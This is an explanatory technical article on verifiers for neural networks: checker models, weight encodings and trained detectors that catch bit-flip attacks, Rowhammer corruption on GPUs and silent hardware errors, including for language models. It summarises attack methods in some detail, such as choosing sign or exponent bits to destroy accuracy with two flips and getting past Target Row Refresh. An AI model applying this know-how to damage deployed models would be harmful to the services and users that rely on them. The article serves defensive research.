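# Checker models and trained detectors for corrupted weights and faulty outputs in neural networks

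## How weights and computations become corrupted

A neural network computes its answers from stored numbers, called weights, through many multiplications and additions. If a weight changes in memory after training, or if the processor makes arithmetic errors, the network still returns an answer in the usual form, such as a class label, a probability, or a paragraph of text. The answer may look normal, and the computer may not report an error. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to add a verifier, any component that judges whether a computation was sound.

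Exact verifiers compute a short code, such as a hash or checksum, from the weights of the task model, which is the network being protected. If the code differs from an earlier one, the weights have changed. Other verifiers are learned. A smaller network can repeat the task so that the system can compare the two answers, a classifier can monitor the weights whose change does the most damage, and a detector can learn to recognize corruption in the task model's internal values or generated text. Which corruption a verifier can catch depends on how the corruption arises and how long it lasts.

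### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Memory holds each weight as a row of binary digits. Many deployed networks use quantized weights: small whole numbers, often of eight bits, which stand for the original values once multiplied by a fixed step size. Computers usually store such signed integers in two's complement, a format in which the top bit counts negatively. The general formula in Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, comes down, for eight bits b₇ to b₀, to

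value = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + 16·b₄ + 8·b₃ + 4·b₂ + 2·b₁ + b₀.

A bit flip changes a stored or computed 0 into a 1 or the reverse, and the damage depends mostly on which bit flips. The weight 5 is 00000101 as a signed 8-bit integer, because 4 + 1 = 5. If the top bit flips, the weight becomes 10000101, or −128 + 4 + 1 = −123. If the bottom bit flips instead, the weight becomes 4, and the network's output will hardly change.

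A floating-point weight consists of a sign bit, exponent bits that set the scale, and fraction bits. Flipping the sign bit negates the weight, while flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides it by a power of two. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. Rakin and colleagues found in simulation that one such flip, in a floating-point weight picked at random, could wreck ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They targeted quantized networks instead because these were harder to disrupt: an 8-bit integer weight stays between −128 and 127 steps whichever bits flip.

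### Flipping bits on purpose

A bit-flip attack flips a few chosen weight bits to damage or steer a model. Most later work stems from the version that Rakin and colleagues published in 2019. Their search measures the network's error on a small batch of inputs (256 images for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes). In each layer, it computes how steeply the error would change with each bit, flips the bit with the steepest effect, records the new error and restores the bit. After testing every layer, it keeps the single flip that raised the error most and repeats the process on the damaged network.

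An attack that flipped 13 of ResNet-18's 93 million bits lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of guessing among 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than 1%. The attack also reduced an 8-bit ResNet-20, a smaller network trained to sort pictures into ten classes, to about the level of guessing after 7 to 17 flips in five trials. It works by finding the sensitive weights, which are those whose change raises the error most.

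Finding them now takes much less computation. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes an attack that needs no search and, in its simplest version, never runs the model. For image models, the attack ranks weights by size, favours the early layers and flips sign bits. Two flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet by 99.8%. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a language model that routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks, or experts, two sign flips in two different experts reduced accuracy from 78% to 0%. Flipping exponent bits can do even more damage in language models. But when the same team flipped sign bits at random across 48 image classifiers, even 100,000 flips did not consistently lower accuracy. The number of flipped bits is therefore a very poor predictor of the harm, and a verifier that handles random faults well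 may have been tested on almost none of the dangerous ones.

Both papers are about which bits to flip, and they largely assume that the attacker can flip them. Galil and colleagues explicitly assume write access to the stored weights. They list several ways to get it, including malicious software with operating-system privileges, compromised firmware, and a rogue peripheral that writes to memory directly. Their list also includes Rowhammer, which matters most here because it requires no permission to write to the victim's memory.

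Rowhammer flips bits in DRAM, the working memory of computers and graphics cards. According to *A Survey of Bit-Flip Attacks on Deep Neural Network* (2023), each DRAM cell stores its bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every row of cells at short intervals. In 2014 Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly activating one row makes the neighbouring rows leak faster. If enough activations occur before the next refresh, a bit in a neighbouring row flips. An attacker can cause this just by reading their own data at high speed. Other techniques, such as disturbing the supply voltage or the clock or aiming a laser at the chip, generally require physical access to the machine, according to the survey.

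Manufacturers responded with Target Row Refresh, in which the memory chip tracks the most frequently activated rows and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers got around this by hammering many decoy rows at once, which overflows the tracker so that it misses the rows used in the actual attack. Chips have also become easier to disturb as they have become denser. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) collects earlier tests in which the number of activations needed for a first bit flip dropped from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in DDR4.

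They extended the attack to discrete GPUs, where most neural networks run. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, they produced eight flips across four memory banks. A single flip in the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight lowered the accuracy of five image classifiers by between 56 and 80 percentage points. The attacker has far less freedom here than in Rakin's search, because only certain weak cells flip. On a GPU shared with the victim, the attacker must first find these cells in its own memory and then get the victim's weights placed on them. The experiment also assumed that the card's error-correcting code was off.

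Error-correcting code (ECC) is the exact check closest to the hardware. The memory stores a few extra bits with each block of data and recomputes them when the block is read. The usual scheme on these cards corrects one flipped bit per block and detects two, but three or more can cause a wrong correction that raises no alarm. *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) reports that for a year NVIDIA's answer to GPU Rowhammer was to switch ECC on. This reduced performance by about 10%, according to Sims in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*.

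ECC was also sufficient only while flips stayed rare. In spring 2026, two further attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, used flips in GPU memory to take over the host computer. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* adds a third, which works even when the IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which memory a device may reach, is enabled. Then Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to hammer the rows next to the victim much harder than the decoys. On the same A6000 model, GPUHammer had produced 16 flips per gigabyte and GDDRHammer 758, while GPUThor produced 114,488. On an RTX A5000, GPUThor produced more than 377,000 per gigabyte. Across four card models, with four banks tested on each, the team counted 387 double flips that ECC would detect but not correct, and two triple flips that it would miss.

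Those counts come from runs with ECC off. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which stops the GPU until someone resets it. The team still obtained administrator rights on the machine, partly because the card keeps using corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds after detecting a double error, before it shuts down. This brings the attack closer to what Galil and colleagues assume, because an attacker with administrator rights can overwrite any weight by ordinary means, and the memory will then compute a valid code for the altered value.

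It is less certain how much of this threatens a working service. Sims noted in 2026 that nobody had reported a real-world Rowhammer attack. The GPU attacks target cards with GDDR6 memory, whereas data-centre models such as the A100 and H100 use stacked high-bandwidth memory. That memory is not immune in principle. The GPUHammer paper cites earlier laboratory tests that produced bit flips in one generation of it at around 20,000 row activations.

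### Corruption without an attacker

Hardware can also produce errors on its own. Silent data corruption is a hardware error that gives a wrong result without raising an error signal. Its causes include particle strikes, fluctuations in voltage or temperature, and manufacturing defects that show up only under heavy load or after months of wear. ECC memory doesn't catch errors in the arithmetic, because the result is already wrong when it reaches memory.

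The best public evidence from real machines comes from *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). A cloud provider gave the team access to 15 nodes (computers that each hold several AI accelerators) that had failed its routine tests because they computed wrong results. The team paired each with a healthy node, trained identical language models on both and compared the numbers. They made execution deterministic, so any difference had to come from the hardware. After each block of computation, they overwrote the faulty node's values with the healthy ones to keep errors from accumulating.

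Twelve of the 15 nodes produced wrong values in that test. The worst got nearly 3% of the values in one type of computation wrong, while others erred on fewer than one in a billion. Errors came in bursts, with long stretches without errors between them. Some wrong values were off by a factor of more than 100, but in any single training step the errors changed the gradient (the correction that training applies to the weights) by at most about 5% of its true size. Over a longer run, the weights still drifted away from those on the healthy node. On some nodes, the model's error jumped suddenly during fine-tuning, which in some cases ruined the model.

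Because the provider had picked these nodes out as faulty, they show the effects of bad hardware but not how common it is. Ma and colleagues cite two developers' figures on frequency. Google's Gemini team estimated that silent data corruption occurs every week or two during training. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, or one every nine days. The two figures agree fairly well, but they describe very large fleets under constant load, and Meta's can include only the corruption that somebody traced. Neither can be converted into a rate per answer for a model that is serving users. The rate on a single machine must be far lower, though some of the faulty nodes in the experiment passed their tests at first and failed only after some training work.

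### How long a fault lasts

A transient fault affects one computation and is gone when the computation is repeated. The standard example is a particle striking an arithmetic unit during a multiplication. Persistent corruption is a changed value that stays in memory until something overwrites it, such as a stored weight altered by a Rowhammer bit flip. Refreshing the memory does not correct the flip, because a refresh preserves whatever value the cell now holds.

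*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes persistent storage failures as easier to detect than transient computation errors, because storage systems commonly carry ECC and similar checks, while a transient error leaves no altered state behind. Inspecting the weights afterwards therefore won't reveal a transient error. Transient errors are easier to recover from, however. Re-execution, or running the task model again on the same input after a flag, normally gets rid of a transient error, but it repeats an error caused by a corrupted weight because it reads the same weight again. Defective processors of the kind that Ma and colleagues studied fall between the two categories, because each wrong product is temporary but the defect remains and may cause another error on the second run.

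### What counts as a fault, and as catching one

A verifier of this kind looks for outputs that differ from what the same model would give for the same input without the fault, so mistakes that the network also makes on perfect hardware don't count. Rakin and colleagues use this standard to search for the bit flips that push the network away from its own clean outputs, but they report the resulting damage as lost accuracy, which depends on the true labels. In *DeepDyve*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) count an attack as successful if the predicted class differs from the one in an attack-free run. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to generated text, counting even one token that differs from the fault-free output as silent data corruption.

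A fault is harmful if it makes the output differ from the fault-free output. If an intact model classifies a stop sign as a yield sign, that is a model error, and a verifier is correct not to flag it. If a flipped bit then makes the model classify the sign correctly, the fault counts as harmful even though it fixed the error. This convention makes it possible to test a verifier without knowing the right answer, by running the model with and without the fault. The token-by-token rule for text is strict, since it gives a harmless change of wording as much weight as a reversed medical instruction.

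Many faults change nothing in the output. Chai and colleagues call these masked, and they separate them both from silent corruption and from errors that crash the program. A check of the output can therefore end in four ways:

| | Verifier flags | Verifier passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful fault | correct detection | false negative |
| Sound computation | false positive | correct pass |

Coverage is the share of harmful faults that the verifier flags. For a verifier that inspects the weights themselves, the bottom row should say "intact weights" instead of "sound computation". If a bit flip corrupts a weight but doesn't change the answer, this verifier is right to flag it, while one that checks only answers is right to let it pass, so coverage figures for the two kinds are hard to compare.

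### Checking a complex machine with a simpler one

The idea of using a second, smaller model as a verifier comes from processor design. Fast processors execute instructions out of order and partly on speculation, which makes them too complex to test exhaustively. A missed flaw in the Pentium's division unit had already cost Intel an estimated $475 million in replacements when Austin, in *DIVA* (1999), proposed adding a simple checker to correct the complex core's errors. The core sends the checker each finished instruction with its inputs and result. The checker recomputes the result, and if the two results differ, the checker's value replaces the core's and the processor restarts from the next instruction.

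The checker can be simple because the core has already computed its inputs and delivers them in program order, so the checker never has to wait for one instruction before starting another. Designers can build it from larger transistors with generous timing margins, which makes it resistant to radiation and electrical noise. It catches both permanent and transient faults in the core. Austin's design assumes that ECC protects the memory and registers, so the checker isn't designed to catch values corrupted in storage.

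DIVA works because an addition has only one correct result, which a slow, simple circuit computes as reliably as a fast, complex one. A checker model, by contrast, is a smaller neural network that does the same task as the task model but has different weights and computes a somewhat different function. Li and colleagues, who applied Austin's idea to neural networks, accept that the two models will never agree on every input. The models' consistency is how often they give the same answer when there is no fault, and each disagreement without a fault is a false positive. A false negative occurs when the checker model gives the same corrupted answer as the task model. In DIVA, the checker's value replaces the wrong one, but a checker model's answer cannot simply replace the task model's because the smaller network is usually less accurate.

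## A smaller checker model that repeats the task

In DeepDyve, the checker model's answer never reaches the user. Li and colleagues use it only to decide whether the task model should run a second time:

1. The task model and the checker model both classify the same input.
2. A comparator checks whether the two class labels match.
3. If they match, the system outputs the task model's label.
4. If they differ, the task model classifies the input again, and the system outputs the new label whether or not it matches the checker's.

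The comparator checks only whether the two models' top labels match. If the task model gives "cat" a probability of 95% and the checker model gives it 40%, the answer still passes as long as both rank "cat" first. Li and colleagues assume that any fault has gone by the second run. If there was no fault, the second run returns the same label as the first, so the system loses time but no accuracy. A weak checker model can therefore waste computation or miss faults, but it can't make the answers worse than those of the task model alone.

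An alternative is to run two full copies of the task model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in slides on an earlier design from the same university, point out that duplication catches every fault that affects only one copy, but uses a lot of power and chip area. Two fault-free copies also give the same label, so they cause no needless re-execution. A smaller network will sometimes disagree with the task model even without a fault, and most of the work in DeepDyve goes into making this rare.

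### Training the checker to copy the task model

Li and colleagues build the checker model by shrinking every layer of the task model. They multiply the number of channels (the feature maps a layer computes) by a width multiplier α between 0 and 1, so with α = 0.1, a layer of 100 channels keeps ten. Accuracy falls slowly as the network shrinks. On a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes, cutting a ResNet-10 to 30% of its width reduced its memory use from 1.23 MB to 0.12 MB and its accuracy from 97.54% to 95.75%.

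Ideally, a checker model copies the intact task model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Suppose the intact task model labels a blurred photograph of a dog as a cat. If the checker model correctly answers "dog", it triggers re-execution, and the second run produces "cat" again. A checker model that also answers "cat" avoids this useless run.

This is why Li and colleagues train it by knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the output probabilities of a large one. The last layer of a classifier produces a score zᵢ, or logit, for each class i. Distillation turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

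pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is a number known as the temperature. At T = 1, the scores 4, 2 and 0 become about 87%, 12% and 2%. At T = 4 they become about 51%, 31% and 19%. The higher temperature brings out the order and spacing of the losing classes, which tells the small network a good deal about where the large one is close to a different answer. The training then minimizes

L = λT² · CE(P_checker at T, P_task at T) + (1 − λ) · CE(P_checker, true label).

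CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities fits another. The first term is smallest when the checker model reproduces the task model's softened probabilities, and the second is smallest when it predicts the true label with certainty. The factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The two terms conflict wherever the task model is wrong, because the first rewards copying the mistake and the second penalizes it. The training data may contain few such cases. Li and colleagues found that their chosen checker models agreed with the task models on almost 100% of the training images, but on new images the agreement ranged from 98.75% for traffic signs to 75.82% for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. This is probably because a large network makes most of its mistakes on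 images outside its training set, so the checker model has little chance to learn them.

### What the checker costs

The checker model runs on every input, and the task model runs again on every mismatch. If one run of the task model costs 1, then

overhead = cost of the checker model + (1 − consistency).

The formula leaves out re-execution after real faults, which are too rare to affect the total. Li and colleagues illustrate it with three hypothetical checker models for a nearly perfect task model. The first has 1% of the task model's size and is right on 80% of inputs, which gives an overhead of about 21%. The second has 5% of the size and is right on 92%, for an overhead of about 13%. The third has 10% of the size and is right on 94%, for an overhead of about 16%. The smallest checker model has the highest overhead because it sends a fifth of inputs back to the task model.

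To find the best size for a real task, they write both costs in terms of α. The arithmetic in a layer is proportional to its input channels times its output channels. The multiplier shrinks both, so the cost of the whole network falls to about α². (This is slightly too low for the first and last layers, since the image keeps its colour channels and the number of classes stays the same.) For the consistency f(α), they train several checker models of different widths and fit a curve of the form

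f(α) = b − c/α.

Li and colleagues offer no theory for this shape. They chose it as a simple curve that matches what they observed: consistency drops steeply for very thin networks and levels off near b for wider ones. The overhead then becomes

O(α) = α² + 1 − f(α) = α² + 1 − b + c/α.

Its derivative, 2α − c/α², is negative for small α and positive for large α. The overhead is therefore lowest where the derivative is zero, at α³ = c/2, or

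α = ∛(c/2).

For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the task model was a ResNet-152 and the fit gave c = 0.003 and b = 0.94. The best width α is then ∛0.0015, or about 0.11. At that width the checker model adds α² ≈ 1.3% and needless re-execution adds 0.06 + 0.003/α ≈ 8.6%, for a predicted overhead of about 9.9%. The measured overhead was 9.18%. Consistency was 91.62%, so needless re-execution accounted for 8.38 points of the overhead and the checker model for only 0.8.

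The same calculation does not work for the traffic signs. The values printed in the paper, c = 0.007 and b = 1.0, give the best width that Li and colleagues report, about 0.15, but they predict an overhead of 6.9%, whereas the table of results lists 2.68%. Most of the gap comes from the consistency at that width, which is 95.4% on the printed curve and 98.75% in the table. Rounding could be responsible. With b = 1.04 the predicted overhead would be 2.9%, although the curve would then give impossible consistencies above 100% for any checker model wider than about 0.18. According to Li and colleagues, the width of 0.15 still fits the overheads they measured, so the printed curve may be good enough for choosing a width, even though it predicts the overhead poorly.

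Splitting the overhead in the same way for all four of their data sets shows how much it depends on the task:

| Data set | Classes | Consistency | Needless re-execution | Checker model | Total overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.62% | 8.38% | 0.80% | 9.18% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 98.75% | 1.25% | 1.43% | 2.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.82% | 24.18% | 3.30% | 27.48% |
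| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 79.19% | 20.81% | 16.10% | 36.91% |

How well a small checker model can match the task model depends less on the number of classes than on the task model's accuracy. Traffic signs have 43 classes, but they are designed to be easy to tell apart, and the task model classified about 99% of them correctly. The task models for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet were right on only 80% and 85% of images, and a small network had trouble matching their outputs. Tiny-ImageNet also required a much larger checker model.

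These percentages count arithmetic operations, not running time. For the traffic-sign system, Li and colleagues report a throughput loss of about 1%.

### Merging classes that the checker confuses

Most of the overhead on CIFAR-10 comes from needless disagreement, so Li and colleagues try to reduce it by giving the checker model an easier task. Dogs and cats are hard to tell apart in these small pictures. If the checker model only has to recognize a "pet", the comparator can accept either "dog" or "cat" from the task model, which avoids many needless runs. But the system can no longer detect a fault that makes the task model label a dog as a cat.

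Whether this is a good bargain depends on how much harm that particular error does. Ordinary coverage counts every harmful fault equally. Li and colleagues therefore define a weighted coverage, in which the system's designer assigns an impact Iᵢⱼ to the error of labelling class i as class j:

weighted coverage = Σ Dᵢⱼ·Iᵢⱼ / Σ Fᵢⱼ·Iᵢⱼ.

Here Fᵢⱼ is the number of faults that change the label from i to j, and Dᵢⱼ is the number of those faults that the comparator catches. Suppose that faults cause 90 errors with an impact of 1 and 10 with an impact of 100. A checker model that catches all the minor errors but only 5 of the serious ones has a coverage of 95%. Its weighted coverage is (90 + 500)/(90 + 1,000), or 54%. If all impacts are equal, the two measures are the same.

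With equal impacts, the CIFAR-10 checker model caught 75.90% of harmful faults, well below its consistency of 91.62%. Fault-injection experiments by Li and colleagues show that the wrong labels cluster in certain classes. They argue that if the labels were spread evenly, coverage would be close to the checker model's accuracy. The most common error was labelling dogs as cats. The pattern was similar in several network designs trained on CIFAR-10, so it seems to come from the task more than from the network. A small network is also likely to mistake a dog for a cat, and its output then matches the corrupted one. This probably explains much of the shortfall.

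The procedure for choosing which classes to merge uses three square tables with a row and a column for each class. The risk probability matrix records how often an injected fault turns class i into class j. The impact matrix holds the weights Iᵢⱼ. The inconsistency matrix records how often the task model answers i and the checker model answers j without any fault. Multiplying the first two entry by entry gives a risk matrix, and the algorithm then works upwards from single classes:

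1. Put each class in a group of its own.
2. Find the two groups with the smallest entry in the risk matrix, since merging them gives up the least weighted coverage.
3. If several pairs tie, which is common because many entries are zero, choose the pair that the two models disagree about most.
4. Merge the pair, add up its rows and columns in the risk and inconsistency matrices, and return to step 2 until only two groups remain.

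For ten classes, this produces eight candidate groupings, one for each number of groups from nine down to two, out of more than 100,000 possible groupings. Li and colleagues test each candidate by fault injection and pick the one that best balances overhead and coverage.

On CIFAR-10 with unequal impacts, the best candidate had eight groups. It cut the overhead by a quarter, from 9.18% to 6.88%, while weighted coverage fell from 86.94% to 86.12%. With equal impacts, the procedure barely reduced the overhead, from 9.18% to 9.11%.

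The saving thus comes almost entirely from the choice of impacts. Li and colleagues gave an impact of 1 to the quarter of classes with the lowest precision (the share of a label's uses that are correct) and an impact of 100 to the rest, reasoning that nobody should rely on labels that the task model often gets wrong. But a low-precision class is one that the network confuses with others, so this weighting barely penalizes the merges that save the most computation. A weighting based on real consequences might penalize them heavily, since two kinds of skin lesion, for example, can be both easy and very dangerous to confuse. Li and colleagues do leave the impacts to the designers of each application and describe their own settings as simulated. Even with better weights, merging ignores the direction of an error. Mistaking a stop sign for a yield sign is far worse than the opposite error, but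 a checker model that treats the two signs as one class misses both.

The paper takes the idea furthest on CIFAR-100, where it sets the impact of the 75 least precise classes to zero and has the comparator ignore mismatches that involve only those classes. This cuts the overhead from 27.48% to 16.17%, and merging cuts it further to 9.88%, with a weighted coverage of 90.66% under random faults. That is close to the paper's main claim of removing 90% of the risk for about 10% more computation, but on this data set it requires leaving three-quarters of the classes unprotected.

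### Copying parts of the network instead

Before DeepDyve, the same group had tried to reduce the overhead of duplication by copying only some of the neurons. *D2NN* (2019) describes a framework that lets the designer trade protection against overhead in small steps. *FT DeepNets* (2022), which copies convolution kernels instead, describes D2NN as an extension of full duplication down to the level of single neurons. A copied neuron does the same arithmetic as the original, so consistency is not a problem and the copy needs no training. However, each copy requires as much computation as the neuron it protects, and a fault elsewhere in the network can go undetected.

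Li and colleagues report that D2NN needed 40% more computation to reach 60% coverage on CIFAR-10, while DeepDyve reached 75.90% with 9.18% more. The comparison is rough because the DeepDyve paper gives the D2NN figures without specifying the network or the faults, and elsewhere it calls the two methods' coverage comparable.

Partial copying can work better if the designer knows which parts of a network are vulnerable. Koylu, Hamdioui and Taouil duplicate only the parts most vulnerable to fault attacks. They report 93% to 99% protection, similar to full duplication, with much less overhead. The attacks differ from those in the DeepDyve experiments, so the percentages can't be used to rank the two methods.

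Feng, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Fault Injection Detection for FPGA-based DNN Execution Using Siamese Path Verification*, build the comparison into the network itself. They wanted clients who rent a cloud accelerator to be able to check its results without retraining the model or installing special software. They pick a neuron y and add a second neuron ỹ with a copy of its incoming weights. Both receive the same inputs, so y = ỹ in an intact network. The next layer compares them with two probe neurons, one that computes ỹ − y and one that computes y − ỹ. Two are needed because the usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. If a bit flip changes y from 3 to 5 while ỹ stays at 3, the first probe gives −2, which ReLU turns into 0, and the second gives 2. Later layers add up all the probes with weights of 1 and carry the sum to the output, where any value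 other than zero means that a weight has changed.

The added neurons leave the original answer alone. If A′ is the weight matrix between two of the original layers and C holds the weights between the added neurons, the enlarged matrix is

[ A′ 0 ]
[ 0 C ].

The zeros keep the added neurons from influencing the original ones, so the network computes what it did before and doesn't need retraining. However, the method detects little besides corruption in the weights it has copied. If the value that enters y is already wrong, the same wrong value enters ỹ, and the two still agree.

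Feng and colleagues tested the defence on a small network for handwritten digits, with three layers of 200, 50 and 10 neurons. They assumed an attacker who changes the weights with the largest absolute values. Without protection, changing 7% of the weights pushed accuracy below 50%. The last layer was the most sensitive, and protecting 20%, 20% and 60% of the weights in the three layers worked better than protecting 30% in each. The protected network also ran in over 60% less time than one with a duplicated model in the style of D2NN. But the defence copies the neurons with the most large weights, and the simulated attacker targets those same weights, so the tests don't show what happens if an attacker chooses others. Feng and colleagues report accuracy under attack but not the rate of detected faults, so their results can't be compared with DeepDyve's coverage.

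A verifier can need even less computation if it doesn't repeat any of the task. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) attaches a tiny network that receives only the task model's logits and checks whether they resemble those of a correct answer. In one example, a bit flip made a digit classifier classify a 5 as a 7. When the intact network classifies a real 7, its score for 6 is normally the lowest, but here it was among the highest. The tiny network is trained to detect such patterns using simulated bit flips. It adds 0.3% to 1.1% to the number of parameters. On five image classifiers, it caught 91% to 95% of the errors and raised false alarms on 3% to 12% of the correct answers. The test contained as many errors as correct answers, a far higher share of errors than in normal operation.

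A DeepDyve checker model needs no examples of faults, since it trains on the intact task model's outputs and the true labels, while the network of Cano-Páez and colleagues needs hundreds of thousands of examples, half of them errors from injected faults. The checker model also receives the input. If a fault produces logits that look perfectly normal for the wrong class, a network that receives only the logits cannot detect the error, but a checker model can still recognize what is in the picture.

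### Language models

No published system up to October 2026 appears to use a smaller language model as a checker the way DeepDyve does, comparing outputs and re-running the large model when a mismatch suggests a hardware fault. Text is harder to compare because an image classifier gives one label, while a language model gives a long series of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a different token is often just as good. If a small model agreed with a large one on 98.75% of tokens, the best consistency in DeepDyve's experiments, and disagreements were independent, about 72% of 100-token answers would still contain at least one mismatch. Re-running those answers in full would take nearly as much computation as running the large model twice, while repeating only the disputed tokens would take much less.

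Language-model services already compare a small and a large model token by token, but they do so for speed. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large target model checks them all in one parallel pass, which is faster than generating them one after another. *DiFR* (2025) puts the typical speedup at two to three times, with no change in the probabilities of the final text. The large model checks the small one, the reverse of DeepDyve. If the draft model is corrupted, the target model rejects more of its proposals and the service slows down, but a corrupted target model may replace good tokens with bad ones.

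The same comparison could reveal a fault in the target model, since a sudden rise in rejected tokens would suggest that one of the two models had changed. This is speculative, and it may not work well. Rejections are a normal part of speculative decoding, so a brief fault would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary mismatch between the models. Many draft models also depend on the target. *An Empirical Study of Speculative Decoding on Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes one method, LayerSkip, that uses the target model's early layers to generate the draft, and others that align the draft with the target's internal features. A corrupted weight in those early layers would affect both the draft and the final answer.

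For language models, researchers have instead mostly built methods that repeat a small part of the work with the full model. DiFR compares the tokens that a service returns with a trusted reference run of the same model, which establishes whether the two are consistent but makes each check computationally intensive. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) proposes repeating only the first token of an answer. A language model processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results in a cache before it generates the first token. The second attempt reuses the cache and processes only the last token of the prompt, so it takes a single short pass. If the two first tokens differ, the system discards the run and starts again.

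The method checks the first token because every later token depends on it. In the fault-injection tests, errors in processing the prompt and generating the first token lowered accuracy by up to 4.65 points. The check caught 82.20% of the damaging faults at this stage and delayed the first token by 3.37%. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the cache, which both attempts then read. It would also miss a corrupted weight, because both attempts would use it, and it does not cover faults in later tokens. The check works best when the model always picks its most probable token, because with random sampling two fault-free attempts can differ.

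*LM-Fix* (2025) describes full duplication of a language model as impractical and repeats a known task instead of the user's. It runs a fixed test input through the model, at intervals or during operation, and compares the result with one recorded when the weights were intact. In its best configuration, it detected up to 99% of single bit flips in the weights and nearly all cases with more than two, and increased running time by about 1% to 7.7%. Comparing the model with its own earlier result avoids disagreements between the model and a smaller checker. But the test misses a transient fault that affects a user's request and is gone before the test input runs.

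*RetryTrigger* (Jiao and Yu, 2026) addresses transient faults. Like DeepDyve, it re-runs the model only when it detects a possible fault, but it replaces the checker model with a small trained classifier. At each step, the classifier receives eleven figures that are already in the language model's output or easy to measure, including the highest token probability, the gap to the runner-up and the time taken. If the classifier flags them as suspicious, the language model repeats that step. On seven models, most of them small, this reduced silent data corruption by 93% on average and added about 4.1% to the running time. Jiao and Yu did not test corrupted weights, and the classifier has to be trained on injected faults to recognize suspicious outputs.

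## A classifier over the most sensitive weights

DeepDyve's checker model can detect a corrupted weight only after the weight has changed an answer. A verifier that inspects the stored weights can detect the corruption earlier, but inspecting all of them takes time, since even ResNet-18 has about 11 million. Bit-flip attacks concentrate on a few sensitive weights, so several research groups have tried to find those in advance and check almost nothing else.

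### Finding the sensitive weights

A network's loss L measures its error on a set of examples. The gradient for a weight w, g = ∂L/∂w, is the rate at which L changes as w changes, so a small change Δw changes the loss by about g·Δw. One backward pass computes the gradients for all the weights, whereas altering each weight in turn and measuring the loss would take millions of runs.

The ranking depends on which change Δw one assumes. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, assume that the attacker reverses the weight's sign. Then w becomes −w, so Δw = −2w and the loss changes by about −2wg. They square this and drop the constant factor:

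sensitivity = (weight × gradient)².

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.0025. A weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 1 scores only 0.0001, although its gradient is ten times as large.

They chose sign changes because attacks tend to cause them. They ran the attack of Rakin and colleagues 50 times on each of several versions of ResNet-20 and ResNet-18 that stored weights with different numbers of bits. In every version, most flips reversed a weight's sign. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight moves it by 128 steps, at least twice as far as flipping any other bit, and always switches it between negative and non-negative.

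Hosseini, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Safeguarding the Intelligence of Neural Networks with Built-in Light-weight Integrity MArks (LIMA)*, found that more than 95% of an attack's flips were in the top two bits. The attack probably uses the second bit because flipping the top bit can move a given weight in only one direction. If the loss rises with the weight and the weight is positive, flipping the top bit makes the weight negative, which lowers the loss as estimated from the gradient. The attacker does more damage in that case by switching on the second bit instead, which raises the weight by 64 steps.

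The HASHTAG score doesn't quite describe these flips. Flipping the top bit of 5 gives −123, not −5, and the change is equally large for every other weight. Within a layer whose weights share a step size, the estimated damage therefore depends only on the gradient. Multiplying by the weight gives small weights too low a score, and Hosseini and colleagues describe weights close to zero as the most vulnerable. The formula suits floating-point weights better, because flipping their sign bit turns w into −w.

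This matters less because Javaheripi and Koushanfar use the scores only to choose layers. They average the five highest scores in each layer because attacks hit each layer at most about five times on average. On ResNet-20, layers 1 and 7 had the highest scores and received most of the flips in 50 attacks.

### Encoding the weights so that small changes don't matter

Liu, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Concurrent weight encoding-based detection for bit-flip attack on neural network accelerators*, describe their method as the first real-time detector of bit-flip attacks on quantized networks. It exploits the way an attack's flips cluster, and encodes only sensitive weights. Noticing every change is not its purpose. Memory also flips bits at random, usually without affecting accuracy, and Liu, Wen and Wang wanted a verifier that separates such harmless flips from an attack. Their method, which later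 papers call WED, works roughly as follows:

1. Before deployment, the defender uses gradients to select the most sensitive weights in a few layers.
2. The defender trains a small classifier that encodes these weights.
3. While the network runs, the classifier encodes the current weights and the system decides whether an attack has occurred.

Two later papers describe the classifier in more detail, but differently. Javaheripi and Koushanfar, whose method competes with WED, write that WED picks weights by the size of their gradients and trains a binary classifier on them. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroPots*, describe a single-layer perceptron that turns the weights into a secret key, which the system compares with the key of the intact network. Their account is probably closer to the design because their team includes Liu and Wen from the original paper. The two descriptions are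 compatible if the yes-or-no decision comes from comparing the keys.

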